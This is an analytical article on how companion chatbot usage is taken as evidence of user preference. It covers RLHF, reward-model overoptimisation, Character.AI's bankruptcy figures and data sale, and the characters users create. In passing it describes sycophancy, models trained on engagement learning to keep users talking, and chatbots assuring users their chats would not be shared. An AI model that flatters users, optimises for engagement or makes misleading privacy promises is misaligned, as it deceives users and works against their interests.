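# What companion app usage shows about human preferences, and what it means for training AI on human feedback

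## How a conversation becomes evidence of preference

On companion apps such as Character.AI, Replika and Chai, people hold long, open-ended conversations with artificial characters, including invented friends, partners, mentors and figures from fiction. The companies behind the apps log what each user does, including how long the conversation runs, which replies the user rejects and whether the user comes back the next day. Some of these companies train their language models on those logs. Developers of general assistants such as ChatGPT train theirs on a related kind of record, in which people pick the better of two replies. In both cases, developers have to infer what people want from what they do, and several different preferences could usually explain the same action.

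### Companion platforms and characters

A companion platform is an app or site for continuing conversation with an artificial character. According to *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026), the companies measure success by how deep the relationship goes and how long it lasts. Someone who asks an assistant to fix a spreadsheet formula and leaves after one answer probably got what they came for, but a visit that short to a companion platform looks like a failure. Two American states now define the category in law. California's Senate Bill 243, from October 2025, covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. New York's narrower law covers only systems that remember the user between sessions, ask about feelings unprompted and keep up a dialogue about personal matters.

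A character is a persona that a large language model (a program that generates text by predicting what comes next) plays based on a name, a description and an opening message. On Character.AI, any user can write one. Lee and Joseph (2026), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, list the main fields: a short description, used as a subtitle; a greeting; a long description of up to 500 characters of text; and a freeform definition of up to 32,000. Of the personas they collected, 33% had a long description and 4% had a definition, so the greeting often provides much of the setup. It appears as the character's first message and sets the scene for both the model and the user. For example, a greeting in which a lighthouse keeper opens the door to a traveller in a storm gives the model a voice to continue and the user a part to play.

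Other platforms work in much the same way. On JanitorAI, creators must write an opening message but can leave out the scenario, according to the site's help page *The Basics*. Text about personality and scenario is permanent, meaning that it is meant to stay in the model's context for the whole chat. The page advises creators to keep permanent text under 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), because the model may lose track of the chat sooner if there is more.

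One model can play any number of characters, so *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the company behind Chai, distinguishes the chatbot, which is the underlying system, from a character, which is that system under a particular prompt. The distinction matters for reading usage data because when someone talks to a lighthouse keeper character for an hour, the reason may be the model, the greeting someone wrote for the character, or the user's own writing, which makes up half the story. *Character Book*, Character.AI's guide for creators, lists four influences on a reply: the creator's text, feedback from earlier conversations such as star ratings, the user's description of themselves, and the current conversation. In the guide's example, a character written for a word game may drop the game once the user starts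 talking about something else.

### What the apps record

A user signal is anything a user does that a company can log as feedback. The obvious ones are sending another message, pressing a button to get a different reply, rating a reply with stars, leaving, and coming back on a later day. Engagement means measured use, and the usual measures are averages of these signals, such as turns per session, where a turn is one user message and the reply to it. Retention is the share of new users who are active again a given number of days after their first conversation. If 1,000 people start on the same day and 200 of them chat again 30 days later, 30-day retention is 20%. Companies often care most about retention, but it is slow and expensive to measure because, as Irvine and colleagues point out, the same users have to stay with the same chatbot for the whole period.

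To find out whether a change affects such numbers, a company runs an A/B test. It randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the averages. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference is strong evidence that the change caused it, rather than the season, the characters or the kind of person who signed up. The test doesn't establish what the users' behaviour means.

Some user actions are better evidence of preference than others. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) observe in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that people reply to a post because it made them angry, click out of curiosity and watch out of temptation. In their statistical model of behaviour on Twitter, a retweet was stronger evidence that the user valued a post than a reply was, and a reply was stronger evidence than a click. On a companion platform, a star rating is the closest thing to an explicit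 verdict, but ratings are scarce; Chai, for example, asked for one on 5% of replies. People sometimes ask for another version of a reply they were happy with, so pressing the retry button is a less explicit verdict than it looks. *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, an account by MiniMax, the company behind the role-play app Talkie, describes users who press "regenerate" at turning points in a story, such as a confession, to curate their own "perfect moment". These users may have liked the first reply and wanted to see if the next was better.

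### How preference data trains a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method for using people's judgements to shape a model's behaviour. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a pipeline that starts with a language model that can already follow instructions.

1. Developers collect comparisons. Annotators, people who judge AI replies for pay under written instructions, see two replies to the same message and mark the better one.
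2. Developers fit a reward model to these choices. This is a second model, which gives any reply a score that predicts how well people will receive it.
3. Developers train the language model against the reward model. The language model generates replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty for drifting far from the starting model helps to stop the text from degenerating.

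A cheaper variant leaves the language model as it is, generates several candidate replies each time and shows the user whichever one scores highest.

The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry formula. For replies A and B with scores rA and rB:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If 100 annotators compare two replies and 73 pick A, the score gap that matches this split is rA − rB = ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. A gap of 2 corresponds to 88% and a gap of 3 to 95%. In practice, developers fit all the scores together by adjusting the reward model to minimize the average of −ln P(chosen reply preferred). At a gap of 1, each annotator who picked A adds 0.31 to the total and each who picked B adds 1.31. With a 73–27 split, the average is lowest at a gap of almost exactly 1.

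The formula depends only on the gaps between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a high score means that a reply beats the alternatives people saw, all of which may have been bad. The formula also gives the same result whatever caused a split vote. If 73 of 100 people choose A, everyone may lean mildly towards A, 73 may firmly want A and 27 firmly want B, or all 100 may want A but some judge carelessly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) accounts for carelessness explicitly by dividing the gap by a noise term, so a gap of 2 with a noise term of 2 produces the same 73% as a gap of 1 with a noise term of 1.

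Companion app users usually see one reply at a time instead of comparing two, so a developer who wants to train on their reactions has to infer a label from what they do next. This is called a pseudo-label, because nobody was asked to judge the reply. Chai's developers, for instance, counted a reply as engaging if the user kept talking after it.

### Overoptimisation

A reward model only approximates the judgements it is trained on, and training a language model hard against it tends to push the language model towards replies where the approximation is poor. Overoptimisation means training a model so far towards a reward model's score that the quality the score is meant to measure stops improving or gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by using one large reward model in place of human judges and training smaller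 reward models on its labels. As they optimised harder against a small model's score, the large model's score rose and then fell. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised model does get better at earning the score, but because the score is the wrong target, the result may be long, confident answers that help nobody more than short ones did.

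More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues proved that the attainable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, provided that training is allowed to move the model far enough from its starting point. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore increases the attainable improvement by about 40%.

Both results treat the judge's verdict as the truth. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the large model's score is the goal by definition. We can't define what companion app users want in the same way. If "the user kept talking" is a poor measure of what the user wants, even a perfect reward model will only predict whether users keep talking, and unlimited data will only make the chatbot better at keeping them talking.

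### Revealed, stated and considered preference

The practice of inferring what people want from their behaviour comes from economics, where Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to infer consumers' preferences from what they buy. Economists call these revealed preferences. A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked, and a considered preference is what they would endorse on reflection. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) gives conditions for the latter: adequate information, a richer set of options than the one at hand, and sufficient self-control. Since those conditions often fail, behaviour is an unreliable guide to considered preference. Some users recognise this. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults designed news feeds around stated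 values, and in their comments they attributed the survival of engagement metrics to platforms' incentives rather than to what users value.

An annotator's choice is hard to classify. It resembles a stated preference because it is deliberate, but the annotator makes it quickly, about text on a screen, and does not have to live with the advice. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes a message should also judge the replies. The worry is sycophancy, models' tendency to flatter and agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests.

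Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the gap between doing and wanting with a bowl of potato chips. A guest who empties the bowl may want more, or may be hoping the host will put it somewhere else. Their model splits a user into an impulsive side, which moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals, and a reflective side, which stops when it has had enough. Suppose that after each item the reflective side still wants more with probability q, and the impulsive side takes over with probability p. For a user who finds the app worth opening, the average session then contains 1/(1 − q) items the user wanted and p/(1 − p) more consumed only on impulse. If q is 0.9 and p is 0.5, that is 10 wanted items and 1 unwanted; if the values are swapped, it is 2 wanted and 9 unwanted. Both kinds of session average 11 items,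 so an A/B test on session length would not distinguish them.

Impulse may well matter less on a companion platform than in the feed the model describes, because chatting takes more effort than scrolling, but how much less would have to be measured. The model also assumes that the reflective side decides whether to open the app, which would make retention better evidence of preference than session length. That advantage shrinks the more people open the app out of habit.

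### From one act to a claim about people

Anyone who trains on user signals in order to give people what is good for them relies, knowingly or not, on a chain of inferences:

- the user did X;
- so the user liked the reply;
- so the user would endorse it on reflection;
- so it was good for the user;
- so other people would want it too.

A user might spend forty turns solving a murder with a detective character, then not answer the message it sends at 11:40 p.m. She may have been bored, or satisfied because the detective had just named the killer and the story was over, or it may have been her bedtime. The log looks the same in all three cases, and a rule that labels the character's messages by whether the user answers will mark the last one as a failure.

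Some of these errors do more harm than others. Users stop for bedtime after good and bad replies alike, so over millions of conversations bedtime mostly adds noise, which more data can offset. Satisfaction causes a systematic error, because a good ending or a character's well-timed "good night" itself leads the user to stop replying. A reward model fitted to such labels will give endings lower scores and cliffhangers higher ones, however much data it gets.

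The other thirty-nine replies all count as successes because she answered each of them. Some of her answers may have been corrections, or attempts to bring the plot back after the detective forgot a suspect. Even if she enjoyed every reply, she had meant to be asleep by half past ten. If someone had asked her at nine whether she wanted a character that would keep her up, she might have said no. Her behaviour would then conflict with her considered preference.

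She might instead look back the next day and call it an evening well spent. She could still be wrong about what it did for her, if the story replaced sleep she needed or a call to a friend. She could also dismiss as wasted an evening that helped her through a bad week. Her log and her opinion aren't enough to establish the evening's effect on her. That requires measuring something like sleep, mood or loneliness, and comparing her with similar people who spent the evening differently.

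Even if a user's evening on a detective story with a chatbot was good for her by every test, it is evidence only about people who like detective stories and choose to spend a night that way. Someone who tried the same character and left after two turns wanted something else, but contributes only two labels to the training data, compared with the first user's forty. Any dataset that counts replies rather than people therefore gives the heaviest users the most weight.

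## Character.AI's usage figures and its bankruptcy record

Companies rarely publish how unevenly people use their platforms, which affects how much the heaviest users count in the data. But Character.AI has had to disclose some totals in bankruptcy court. Its parent company, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on October 12, 2026. The next day its chief executive, Colin Adams, gave the court a sworn account of how many people used the platform, what it earned and what it cost to run.

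### How many people use it

Adams counted about 12 million monthly active users worldwide. He said that usage "varies widely" but that active users average about 120 minutes a day, which *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) called unusually high for any consumer app. Two weeks later, the U.S. Trustee's office, the arm of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, gave the same numbers when it asked the court to protect users' privacy. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) then reported that customers "typically" spend two hours a day, which is a stronger claim than an average supports. All of these figures seem to come from the company, so they amount to one measurement.

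Other counts in circulation are larger, because they cover different things:

| Count | What it covers | When |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million | Monthly active users worldwide | October 2026 |
| More than 20 million | Monthly users, in press reports | January 2026 |
| More than 21 million | US accounts, of which 2.1 million belong to minors | November 2026 |
| About 163 million | Current and past users worldwide | October 2026 |

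The press figure comes from The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law*. It may have been out of date when published, since Sacra, an investor research site, dates a company figure of 20 million to early 2024. The fall to 12 million could therefore have happened at almost any time between early 2024 and the article's publication, or after it.

The 21 million figure comes from a coalition of 42 attorneys general who oppose the sale of users' chats, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Accounts remain after people stop using the app, and one person can open several, so the United States alone can have more accounts than the world has active users. The count of minors is based on how the accounts are registered, so a fourteen-year-old who gave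 a false birth year may well be counted as an adult.

The largest figure, 163 million current and past users, appears in a footnote in Character.AI's bankruptcy filings. The company's lawyers argued there that emailing all of them about the bankruptcy would cost too much, according to *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo, 2026). Elsewhere in the same set of filings, the lawyers wrote of "tens of millions" of users and of consumers "in the millions".

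Dividing 12 million by 163 million shows that about 7% of everyone who ever used Character.AI was active in a given month. This isn't a retention rate, because it mixes people who joined last week with people who joined in 2022 and counts as lost the minors whom the company itself shut out. Still, it helps correct the impression given by the two-hour average, which leaves out most people who tried the platform because they are not using it.

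### What a two-hour average covers

Even among current users, the average could cover everyone who opened the app at least once that month, or only the people who opened it on a given day. Suppose someone uses Character.AI on two days a month, for two hours each time. She averages 120 minutes a day over the days she uses it, but 8 minutes a day over a 30-day month. If Adams meant all monthly users, 12 million people spent about 720 million hours a month on the platform. If he meant daily users, and a quarter of the monthly users show up on a typical day, the total was 180 million hours.

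An average is also compatible with very different patterns of use. Take 100 imaginary users:

- 70 of them chat for half an hour a day;
- 20 chat for three and a quarter hours;
- 10 chat for ten hours.

The mean is two hours, but nobody in the group chats for close to that long. The median user chats for 30 minutes, and the ten heaviest users produce half of all the conversation. Another imaginary group of 100 people could have the same mean with everyone chatting for between 90 and 150 minutes. Half an hour of interactive fiction in the evening is an ordinary hobby, while ten hours a day leaves little time for anything else, so we'd want to know which group real users more closely resemble before interpreting the average as a preference or a habit.

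The average also changes when people leave. In The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*, an earlier chief executive, Karandeep Anand, gave it as 80 minutes a day, with 20 million monthly users. That was close to YouTube (84 minutes) and behind TikTok (95). The later rise to 120 minutes does not necessarily mean that users became more enthusiastic. If the 8 million users who left between the two statements had averaged 20 minutes a day, and the 12 million who stayed had not changed their behavior, the average would still have risen from 80 to 120 minutes, while total time would have fallen by a tenth.

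This assumes that both executives calculated the average the same way, which can't be determined from the figures. Rijo points out that it is unclear whether the company measured the 120 minutes before or after it stopped minors from chatting freely.

### What people spent, and what it cost

Subscriptions brought in $0.6 million in January 2024 and $2.8 million in August 2026. Advertising added $2.5 million that August, bringing the total to $5.3 million, the company's highest for any month. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that the news site 404 Media took from Adams's declaration. The company spent $13.8 million a month on compute (the processors that train and run the models) in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026 it spent $56.1 million on compute, or about $7 million a month. After salaries and other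 expenses, the company was still losing $8–9 million a month in August.

Adams gave no number of subscribers, but we can estimate it. Sacra lists the subscription at $9.99 a month, so $2.8 million corresponds to about 280,000 subscribers, or 2.3% of 12 million monthly users. If app stores keep 30% of each payment and the company reports only the rest, the same revenue implies 400,000 subscribers, or 3.3%. Discounts would raise the estimate. One-off in-app purchases, which the company introduced in early 2026, would lower it if the company booked them with subscriptions. About 2–4% seems a fair guess. In December 2024 the company reportedly had 139,000 subscribers, which would have been 0.7% of 20 million users. The number of subscribers thus appears to have at least doubled, and the share of users who paid grew faster, partly because so many non-paying users had left.

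The share of users who paid, one in 30 or 40, measures demand for the subscription's extras, not how many users valued the conversations. Chatting was free, and the subscription bought faster replies, priority at busy times, and features such as voice calls. Someone who would pay $50 a month rather than lose a favorite character, but who doesn't mind waiting a few seconds for a reply, is counted as a non-paying user.

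Hours of use are a weak guide to what people prefer. Someone who spends two hours on a free app may have chosen it over poor alternatives, or may have kept using it without really deciding to. Advertising revenue is an even weaker guide, because it comes from advertisers and rises with users' attention whether or not they are glad they gave it.

Character.AI's August revenue was 44 cents for each of its 12 million monthly users. Total costs were $13–14 million, so about $1.15 per user would have covered them. That is very little for a month of something that people supposedly use for two hours a day, but no company can collect it from everyone, since many users would leave when first asked for a card number. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence about how much people liked Character.AI, though it does show that the company could not earn enough from their use to cover its costs.

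People pay for other companion apps. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) puts the sector's mobile revenue at $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times that of the same quarter in 2023. Three months at Character.AI's record level would bring in $16 million, so one of the best-known companion platforms took in at most about a tenth of the sector's figure. Its revenue was probably low partly because it gave so much away.

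Advertising also changed the company's incentives. Under a subscription, a member's extra hour adds compute costs but no direct revenue, while ads bring in some money for every extra hour. On the generous reading of the two-hour average, an hour of chat in 2026 cost about one cent in compute and earned about a third of a cent from ads. Longer conversations still lost money, but less than before, so the company had more reason to want them.

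### Three changes at once

Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, Character.AI introduced advertising, barred minors from open-ended chat, and moved to cheaper models. If usage had fallen sharply after one of these changes and held steady after the others, that could, in principle, show what users cared about.

Character.AI began showing ads in its app in mid-2025. Monthly ad revenue grew fivefold from July 2025 to August 2026, helped by a new agreement with an advertising provider in March 2026. This growth doesn't show how users responded to the ads, because revenue could have risen through more ads per hour of use, a higher price per ad, or more hours of use.

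In late October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended chat by November 25. Until then, they could chat for at most two hours a day, and that cap would shrink each week (Fortune, 2025). The starting cap was about the same as the average daily use that Adams later gave for all users. According to his declaration, the restrictions took several months to complete.

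This ban surely explains some of the drop from 20 million monthly users to 12 million. The attorneys general found 2.1 million US accounts registered to minors, which would make up about a quarter of the drop even if every one had been active. The rest would have to be minors in other countries, minors registered as adults, accounts deleted before the count, or adults who left for their own reasons. Departures caused by a ban are also weak evidence about preference, because those users did not choose to leave. How they spent the time afterwards would be more informative. Some may have moved to other companion apps and others may have slept more, but the company's totals don't separate the two groups.

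The timing of the change of models is the hardest to establish. Adams wrote that the company cut costs by moving to cheaper processors and by "post-training open-weight models rather than developing proprietary foundation models". That is, it stopped building its own large models from scratch and adapted models that other developers had released for download. If the published averages are taken at face value, total hours of use may have been about the same in 2024 and 2026, while compute spending roughly halved. Some of that saving came from no longer training new models, so the cost of producing each reply didn't necessarily halve.

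It is unclear whether Character.AI's replies got worse, because no published test compares users' ratings of the old and new models. In *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, the journalist Koebler (2026) writes that the company "enshittified" its product, slang for letting a service decay to make more money from it, and that this failed to save the business. His outlet, 404 Media, had made the same complaint earlier. Koebler is judging the product as a whole, including its ads.

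Neither time spent nor the number of users reliably shows whether people preferred the cheaper, ad-filled version. Average time spent rose 50%, from 80 minutes to 120, while the number of users fell 40%. The changes to the service overlapped, the company was losing staff and defending lawsuits at the same time, and there are no public monthly figures to compare with the dates of the changes. An A/B test among adult users could have isolated the effect of the models, but if Character.AI ran one, it hasn't published the result.

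### What is still missing

The most useful missing record is user retention after a day, a month and a year. Separate retention figures for people who joined before and after the change of models would be better evidence about the models than any average. The distribution of time spent would be nearly as useful, even if it gave only the median and the share of all minutes that came from the heaviest 1% and 10% of users.

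Both figures would need a breakdown by age and by whether people were writing adventure stories or talking to a partner, because a single figure for the platform combines uses that may have little in common. They would show how many people the two-hour average describes, but not whether those people benefited.

The chat histories needed for such an analysis exist. A company would also need them to train a model on how Character.AI's users behave, and they are now the most disputed asset in the bankruptcy.

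### Who gets the conversations

When Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy, it told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that its privacy policy still protected their information and that they could export their data or delete their accounts. The U.S. Trustee's office, however, called the policy "ambiguous", noted that the company had revised it on July 1 while looking for a buyer, and asked for an independent privacy ombudsman to advise the court. It also quoted one of the platform's chatbots telling a user that nothing would be shared without explicit permission. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that a character posing as a therapist made a similar promise in tests by two consumer groups.

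In mid-November the company named an opening bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day and offered $10 million. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the signed contract required a court order letting chats and account data move to the buyer without further consent. Under the contract, the seller's promises about user consent, age checks and regulators lapsed on the day of closing, and the buyer made no commitments about privacy or safety for the period after closing.

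The attorneys general objected on November 23, arguing that those terms would let the buyer ignore deletion requests, resell the data, and use it for any purpose. They pointed out that the company had told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Each chat would come with the user's profile and IP address, and in some cases a risk score the company had assigned to the user. The states wanted the court to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale and to attach conditions that protect users.

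They won part of this. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the bidder's backer was identified as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, before the judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder. The court also ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman, who must report before any assets change hands, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

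Smirks and Pangs won the auction at the start of December with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. The cash comes to about $2 per monthly user, for a platform that investors had valued at $1 billion in 2023. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. Adults' accounts, characters and chat histories will move with the platform so that people can keep using them, but the accounts and data of users under 18 will not. According to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026), Disney is paying $20 million for a separate license that covers training and safety code but not user data or finished models. The court still has to approve both deals, at a hearing set for December 7 and 8, and the company expects to close them around December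 31.

If the court approves the sale, the new owner will hold the models and years of adults' conversations. The chats alone are enough to produce pseudo-labels for training, but whether the owner may use them that way depends largely on the court's order. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that a buyer would inherit the old privacy policy and could change it only with users' consent. The attorneys general, however, read the November contract as freeing the buyer from the policy altogether.

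Jones argues that the company may have built its models from data it had no right to collect, and that the court should find out before the models are sold. If the company trained any of them on minors' chats, the buyer will get whatever the models learned from those chats, even though the sale excludes minors' data.

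## What users of Character.AI create and share

Character.AI's chat logs are private, apart from a small set that users donated, so researchers have studied the characters people publish and the conversations they post elsewhere. Neither source shows what a typical user enjoys, but together they give a fairly clear picture of the stories people set up. In many of these stories, the user faces a character who is colder, stronger or more dangerous than they are.

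### Two million opening messages

Lee and Joseph analysed the greetings of 2,135,118 Character.AI characters. They collected characters through a snowball sample between July 2024 and January 2025. Their software visited the creators featured on the site's front page, then everyone those creators followed, then everyone those people followed, and so on. It took up to five public characters at random from each user, which produced about 3 million characters from 1.27 million users. They kept only the greetings that were in English and longer than 50 letters.

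The researchers first asked how many characters belong to a fandom, meaning they come from existing fiction or are based on a celebrity. Software picked out the names in each greeting and linked those that appeared together more often than chance would predict, so names from the same anime series, for example, tended to form a cluster. Three language models then matched the names to fandoms, and one researcher checked the results. The final list had 6,179 names from 547 fandoms.

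Lee and Joseph gave two estimates of the share of characters that belong to a fandom, because a first name alone is weak evidence. "Levi", for example, could be the soldier from *Attack on Titan* or a boyfriend a user invented. If any name on the list counts, the share is 53.8%. If a character counts only with a full name or two names from the same fandom, it is 25.5%.

One in four is best read as a minimum. When two people checked 150 greetings by hand, they assigned a fandom to every character that passed the strict test, but also to 65% of those with only a single one-word name from the list and 50% of those with no listed name. If those rates held for the whole set, about two-thirds of characters would belong to a fandom, though this estimate is rough because each rate comes from only 30 greetings. But in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) found a similar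 share, 57%, when they used a language model to label a random sample of 1,000 English-language characters.

Characters from anime and other animated series account for 39% of the use of fandom characters, and those from video games account for 17%. Imitations of real people, mostly K-pop singers, account for about a tenth.

To find recurring plots, Lee and Joseph hid the names and used software to group greetings with similar text. People shown a greeting and four possible plots agreed with the software 69% of the time, against 20% by chance, so the groups are real but their sizes are approximate. The most popular romantic plot was a shy crush at school. Another large group involved trouble with a boyfriend or husband, who might be jealous, distant, unfaithful or abusive. The user often has to win his affection. In plots about arranged marriage, the groom is often a prince or a mafia boss,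 and one partner is happier about the match than the other.

Some greetings let users explore gender. In one group, the user plays a transgender person who is coming out or is discovered wearing a chest binder. In another, magic changes the user's sex. Other groups offer therapists, or partners who comfort an autistic user during a meltdown. In a few greetings, creators take requests for new characters or advertise their social media accounts instead of starting a story.

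### The part written for the user

A greeting often gives a role to the user as well as to the character. Lee and Joseph asked two students, who did not know the purpose of the study, to compare the user with the other people in 300 random greetings each. The students judged the user to be less powerful in 42.8% of cases and more powerful in 16.8%, and in the rest the two sides were about equal or the greeting was unclear. The user was therefore less powerful in about 72% of the cases with a clear difference. The students also judged the user to be more feminine than the others in 33.3% of cases and less feminine in 9.7%.

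In the greetings, the descriptions most typical of other people included "rude", "cold" and "bully", while those most typical of the user included "alone", "a new student" and "pregnant".

Kieserman and colleagues, most of them at New York University, read all the text that creators had written for the random sample of 1,000 characters and for 1,468 characters that ranked highest by use or by upvotes.

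| Feature of the character's text | Most popular | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Imbalance of power | 26% | 16% |
| Obsessive or controlling attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| School setting | 20% | 14% |
| Organised crime | 8% | 3% |
| Existing fandom | 39% | 57% |

They found fewer power imbalances than Lee and Joseph did, probably because they looked for marked differences, such as a boss and an assistant, while the students had to say who was stronger even if the gap was small. The violence category includes both characters who hit or humiliate the user and hired killers who are gentle with the user but violent to everyone else.

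Obsession, violence and organised crime are each about twice as common among the popular characters as among the random ones. This is better evidence of demand than the number of such characters, because popularity depends on what users did once the characters were available.

### What a popular character is evidence of

Creating a character takes a few minutes and shows that one person wanted it to exist. The creator may have made it for private use, for an audience or to try out the tool. Most characters attract little use. In Lee and Joseph's data, the median character had 373 interactions and one like, while the top 1.6% of characters (about 48,000) accounted for over 80% of all interactions. Counting every character equally therefore measures what creators make, which could differ greatly from what users spend their time on.

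It is also unclear what counts as an interaction. Lee and Joseph describe interactions as chats, but Kieserman and colleagues describe them as messages exchanged. Messages seem more plausible, because the most used character in Lee and Joseph's data, a version of Scaramouche from the game *Genshin Impact*, had 457 million interactions, or about 23 for each of the platform's roughly 20 million monthly users at the time. If interactions are messages, a few devoted users can make a character look popular, and the median character's 373 interactions could all come from one person.

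Upvotes are closer than interaction counts to a judgment of a character, and the two measures can rank characters differently. Kieserman and colleagues quote one character who opens by asking the user to be theirs, and another, a school bully, who sneers at the user for looking weak. The bully had 44% more interactions but only a ninth as many upvotes. Perhaps people enjoyed the bully for longer but didn't think to upvote it, or perhaps the quarrel kept them typing.

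Popularity also depends on ranking. Suppose two creators publish equally good versions of the same anime villain, but only one version gets a place on the front page. More people will try that version, and its rising interaction count may help it stay there. After a year it could have a thousand times as many interactions as the other. A model trained on chats in proportion to their volume would learn mostly from characters like this, unless its developers capped how much data each character could contribute.

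Both samples favour visible characters. Lee and Joseph's software found creators only through the front page or their followers, and it could not access private characters. Kieserman and colleagues started from a list of characters selected by the company, which left out some popular ones, including versions of Elon Musk and Harry Potter. They then added every public character by the same creators, an average of 17 per creator. Their random sample therefore gives more weight to prolific creators than Lee and Joseph's, which included at most five characters per creator.

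Character.AI blocks sexual content and has tightened its rules over the years, so its records understate the demand for such content by an unknown amount. Violence and cruelty got through the filters more easily, which may partly explain why they are so prominent.

### Conversations that users chose to share

PIPPA (Gosling and Dale, 2023), a set of 25,940 conversations with 1,254 characters, is the closest thing to a public sample of Character.AI's logs. Starting in December 2022, volunteers used a small program to copy their own chats from the website. They belonged to PygmalionAI, a community that wanted to build role-play models anyone could use, and they could keep their chats out of the public release. The sample therefore reflects enthusiasts and the chats they were willing to share. Anime, fantasy and action were the most common categories, which Gosling and Dale attribute to the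 community's tastes.

PIPPA is most useful for showing how long conversations are. Even among enthusiasts, most were short. The median was 10 messages, although the mean was 40. The longest conversation had 11,491 messages, about 1% of all the messages in a set of nearly 26,000 conversations.

*Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) studied a more selective sample, over 30,000 screenshots of companion chats that people had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. The screenshots came from forums about Replika, Chai, Character.AI and similar apps, and typically showed five messages. Software scored each message from 0 to 1 on eight emotions. When a user's message scored 0.3 higher on joy, the chatbot's reply scored about 0.1 higher. The link was nearly as strong for love and about a third as strong for anger. The researchers call this emotional mirroring, though the chatbots'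 messages were on average more joyful and less angry than the users'.

Some of the evidence for mirroring is weaker than it looks. The researchers report that the emotional profiles of messages and replies had an average similarity of 0.46, significantly above zero. But the scores used to calculate similarity can't be negative, so the similarity can't be either, and almost any set of conversations would produce an average significantly above zero. The comparison with randomly paired conversations is more convincing, because real partners followed each other's emotions more closely than random ones did.

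Still, the chatbots' mirroring doesn't show that users wanted it. If a user writes that the dragon is dead and the village is celebrating, any sensible reply will be joyful. The screenshots also reflect what people thought worth posting. More than a quarter contained sexual, violent, harassing or self-harm content that a moderation tool rated as extreme, and when a chatbot's reply contained such content, the most common theme in the comments was amusement. Chu and colleagues warn that such excerpts over-represent extreme exchanges.

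The public traces also come from different groups of people. Chu and colleagues inferred from members' other forums that the companion forums lean young and male. In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) studied 4,172 users of Character.AI's official server on the chat platform Discord, before the ban on minors took effect. Half were aged 13 to 17, 62% were female or non-binary, and most made their own characters. The greetings fit the Discord group better, because they tend to cast the user as feminine, and 87% of popular characters with a stated gender include a man. A developer who treated Reddit screenshots as typical might therefore learn from an unrepresentative group.

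Kieserman and colleagues read 2,078 Reddit posts about Character.AI, where role-players described what they liked and disliked. Some people used it to get past writer's block, and one liked that the story no longer contained only their own ideas. Others wanted to feel loved, or to rehearse situations that had distressed them, where nobody could get hurt. Some complained that characters turned romantic too soon. One user wanted a character to fall in love with them but was annoyed when she proposed after a single compliment. Complaints about too little sexual content were far more common, and people also resented filters that cut off a reply at the climax of a scene. Several believed that stricter filtering had made characters dull and passive.

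These posts show that the same act can please or annoy the same person depending on when it comes in the story. We can't tell from them how common each view is, because the researchers chose 830 of them for being about "addiction", and someone put off by an unwanted advance may have left without posting.

In NYU Tandon's *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions*, Kieserman compares the characters to fan fiction and doubts that they are mainly a substitute for companionship. The descriptions support her comparison, since jealous princes and mafia husbands are stock figures of romance novels. But a character's description doesn't determine how people use it, and some users may treat the mafia husband as a partner they talk to every night rather than as an evening's story.

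### Preferences that depend on the story

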